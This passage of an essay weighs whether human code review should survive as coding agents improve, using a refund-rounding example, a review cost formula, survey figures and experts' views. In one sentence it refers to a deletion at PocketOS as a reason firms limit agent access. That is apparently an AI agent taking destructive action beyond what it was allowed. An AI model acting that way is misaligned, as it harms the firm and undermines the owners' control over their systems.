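The first job is partly a matter of ability. Cognition found that models still struggle to infer what users intend, and a better model would need fewer instructions. But if the shop's owner decides to round refunds up as a gesture of goodwill, Patch A, which overpays by two cents, does what the owner wants. Even a model that predicted the owner's wishes perfectly would have no right to make that decision unless the owner delegated it.

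Owners can delegate much of the work. Cate (2026), in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, describes a team whose agents produce about 50 pull requests a day. People review a specification for each large feature, ideally one that includes sketches of the screens. A separate Claude chat then acts as the product owner, the role that normally decides what a feature should do. People still say what they want, but mostly once per feature.

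Knowing what other people want may be harder. According to Eastwood, the number of new apps in four popular app stores has risen since early 2025, but downloads and reviews haven't. Most of the extra apps apparently have few or no users. Writing code faster doesn't help developers learn what people want, though a model could help by studying potential customers.

Whether a model has the facts it needs depends mostly on its access. Without the accounting system's logs, or anyone to ask, even a much better model could only guess that something like the $3.33 rule might exist. Firms sometimes have good reason to refuse access, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. They would probably give more reliable models more access, so better models would help indirectly. Some facts, such as an accountant's plan to drop the rule next month, would still exist only in people's heads, so the agent would have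 to ask the accountant and get an answer.

Better models could take over much more of the judging. People do it now partly because agents make mistakes, and partly because mistakes can cost more than a review. Let *p* be the chance that a patch is bad after all the automatic checks, *c* the chance that a human reviewer catches a bad patch, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *R* the cost of the review. If we ignore the other benefits of review, it's worth paying for when

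*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*.

Suppose 4 percent of patches are bad, the reviewer catches half of them, and a review costs $50. Review is then worthwhile if a bad patch would cost more than $2,500. If a better model reduces the share of bad patches to 0.4 percent, the threshold rises to $25,000. It rises further if the remaining bad patches are harder for a person to spot.

By this calculation, as models improve, people would gradually come to review only the riskiest changes. Patch A's two extra cents would cost the shop $200 over 10,000 orders, too little to justify a review by either threshold. A patch that paid every refund twice could easily justify one. But someone has to estimate *L* before knowing what is wrong with the patch, and 68 percent of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

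The last job is being accountable for the change, which doesn't depend on ability. A company can dismiss an engineer or sue a supplier, but it can't do either to a language model. LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 percent chose the person who approved it.

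People can be accountable for code without reading it. A shop owner already answers to customers for purchased software that the owner could never have reviewed. Owners manage this by choosing suppliers carefully, testing what they buy and paying for mistakes. They could treat an agent's code the same way, but an owner who accepts responsibility without any way to check the code is gambling.

### Should human review survive?

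In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can serve every goal of code review faster and at lower cost than people can. He calls it a dead end to have agents write code and require people to review it, saying that people can't keep up and that their reviews give no meaningful assurance.

The queues support Monperrus's claim that people can't keep up, and LeadDev's survey gives some support to his doubts about their reviews. But at Chen and Stratton's firms, bug reports didn't rise along with the amount of code, though one might expect them to if human review gave no real assurance. Keeping code understandable to other engineers, which is one goal of review, is also harder to hand over to agents than Monperrus allows. An agent can check that code is clear and can explain it, but people learn less about a program if they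 never read the changes. That matters only as long as people need to understand the program, and some of the teams that have dropped human review are assuming that people won't need to.

Woodruff disagrees and calls review a safeguard working under a heavy load. He attributes much of the gap between code written and software finished to reviewers catching bad patches and sending them back. That must explain some of the gap, but patches also wait in queues, and extra code doesn't always add anything users need.

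Woodruff worries most about a forecast in the November paper, in which Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises 341.4 percent. Woodruff expects managers to see that figure and demand faster reviews. Managers could get faster reviews through smaller changes and better tests, or by letting one model approve whatever another wrote. Either approach would shorten the time to approval.

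Firms can also choose a policy between these two. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. Gill would have an engineer who owns the area review any change to payments, permissions or database structure, whoever wrote it, so a person would review both refund patches. CodeRabbit also tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and if an engineer has shipped risky changes without asking for a review, it sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer. Gill's company sells AI review, but this policy follows the same logic as the calculation above. The analyst Paul Nashawaty would also use AI reviewers, but would never let the agent that wrote the code make the final judgment.

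In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where someone can verify the answer and on open-ended ones. Such a gap is a reason to expect some jobs to move to agents much sooner than others. They also think that changes in people and organisations, more than the abilities of models, will determine how fast AI affects the world. Chen and Stratton's results fit this view of people and organisations well, since coding sped up as soon as firms adopted agents but the amount of finished work barely increased.

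The first claim fits the refund case. Checking that refund lines add up to $10.00 is a verifiable task, and agents can already do it. Asking where else in the company a line of $3.34 might cause a problem is open-ended, because no test can confirm that a reviewer has thought of everything. But people can turn open-ended tasks into verifiable ones, as FrontierCode's maintainers did when they wrote their criteria. If agents learn to write such criteria, more of the judging will become verifiable and people will have less reason to do it themselves.
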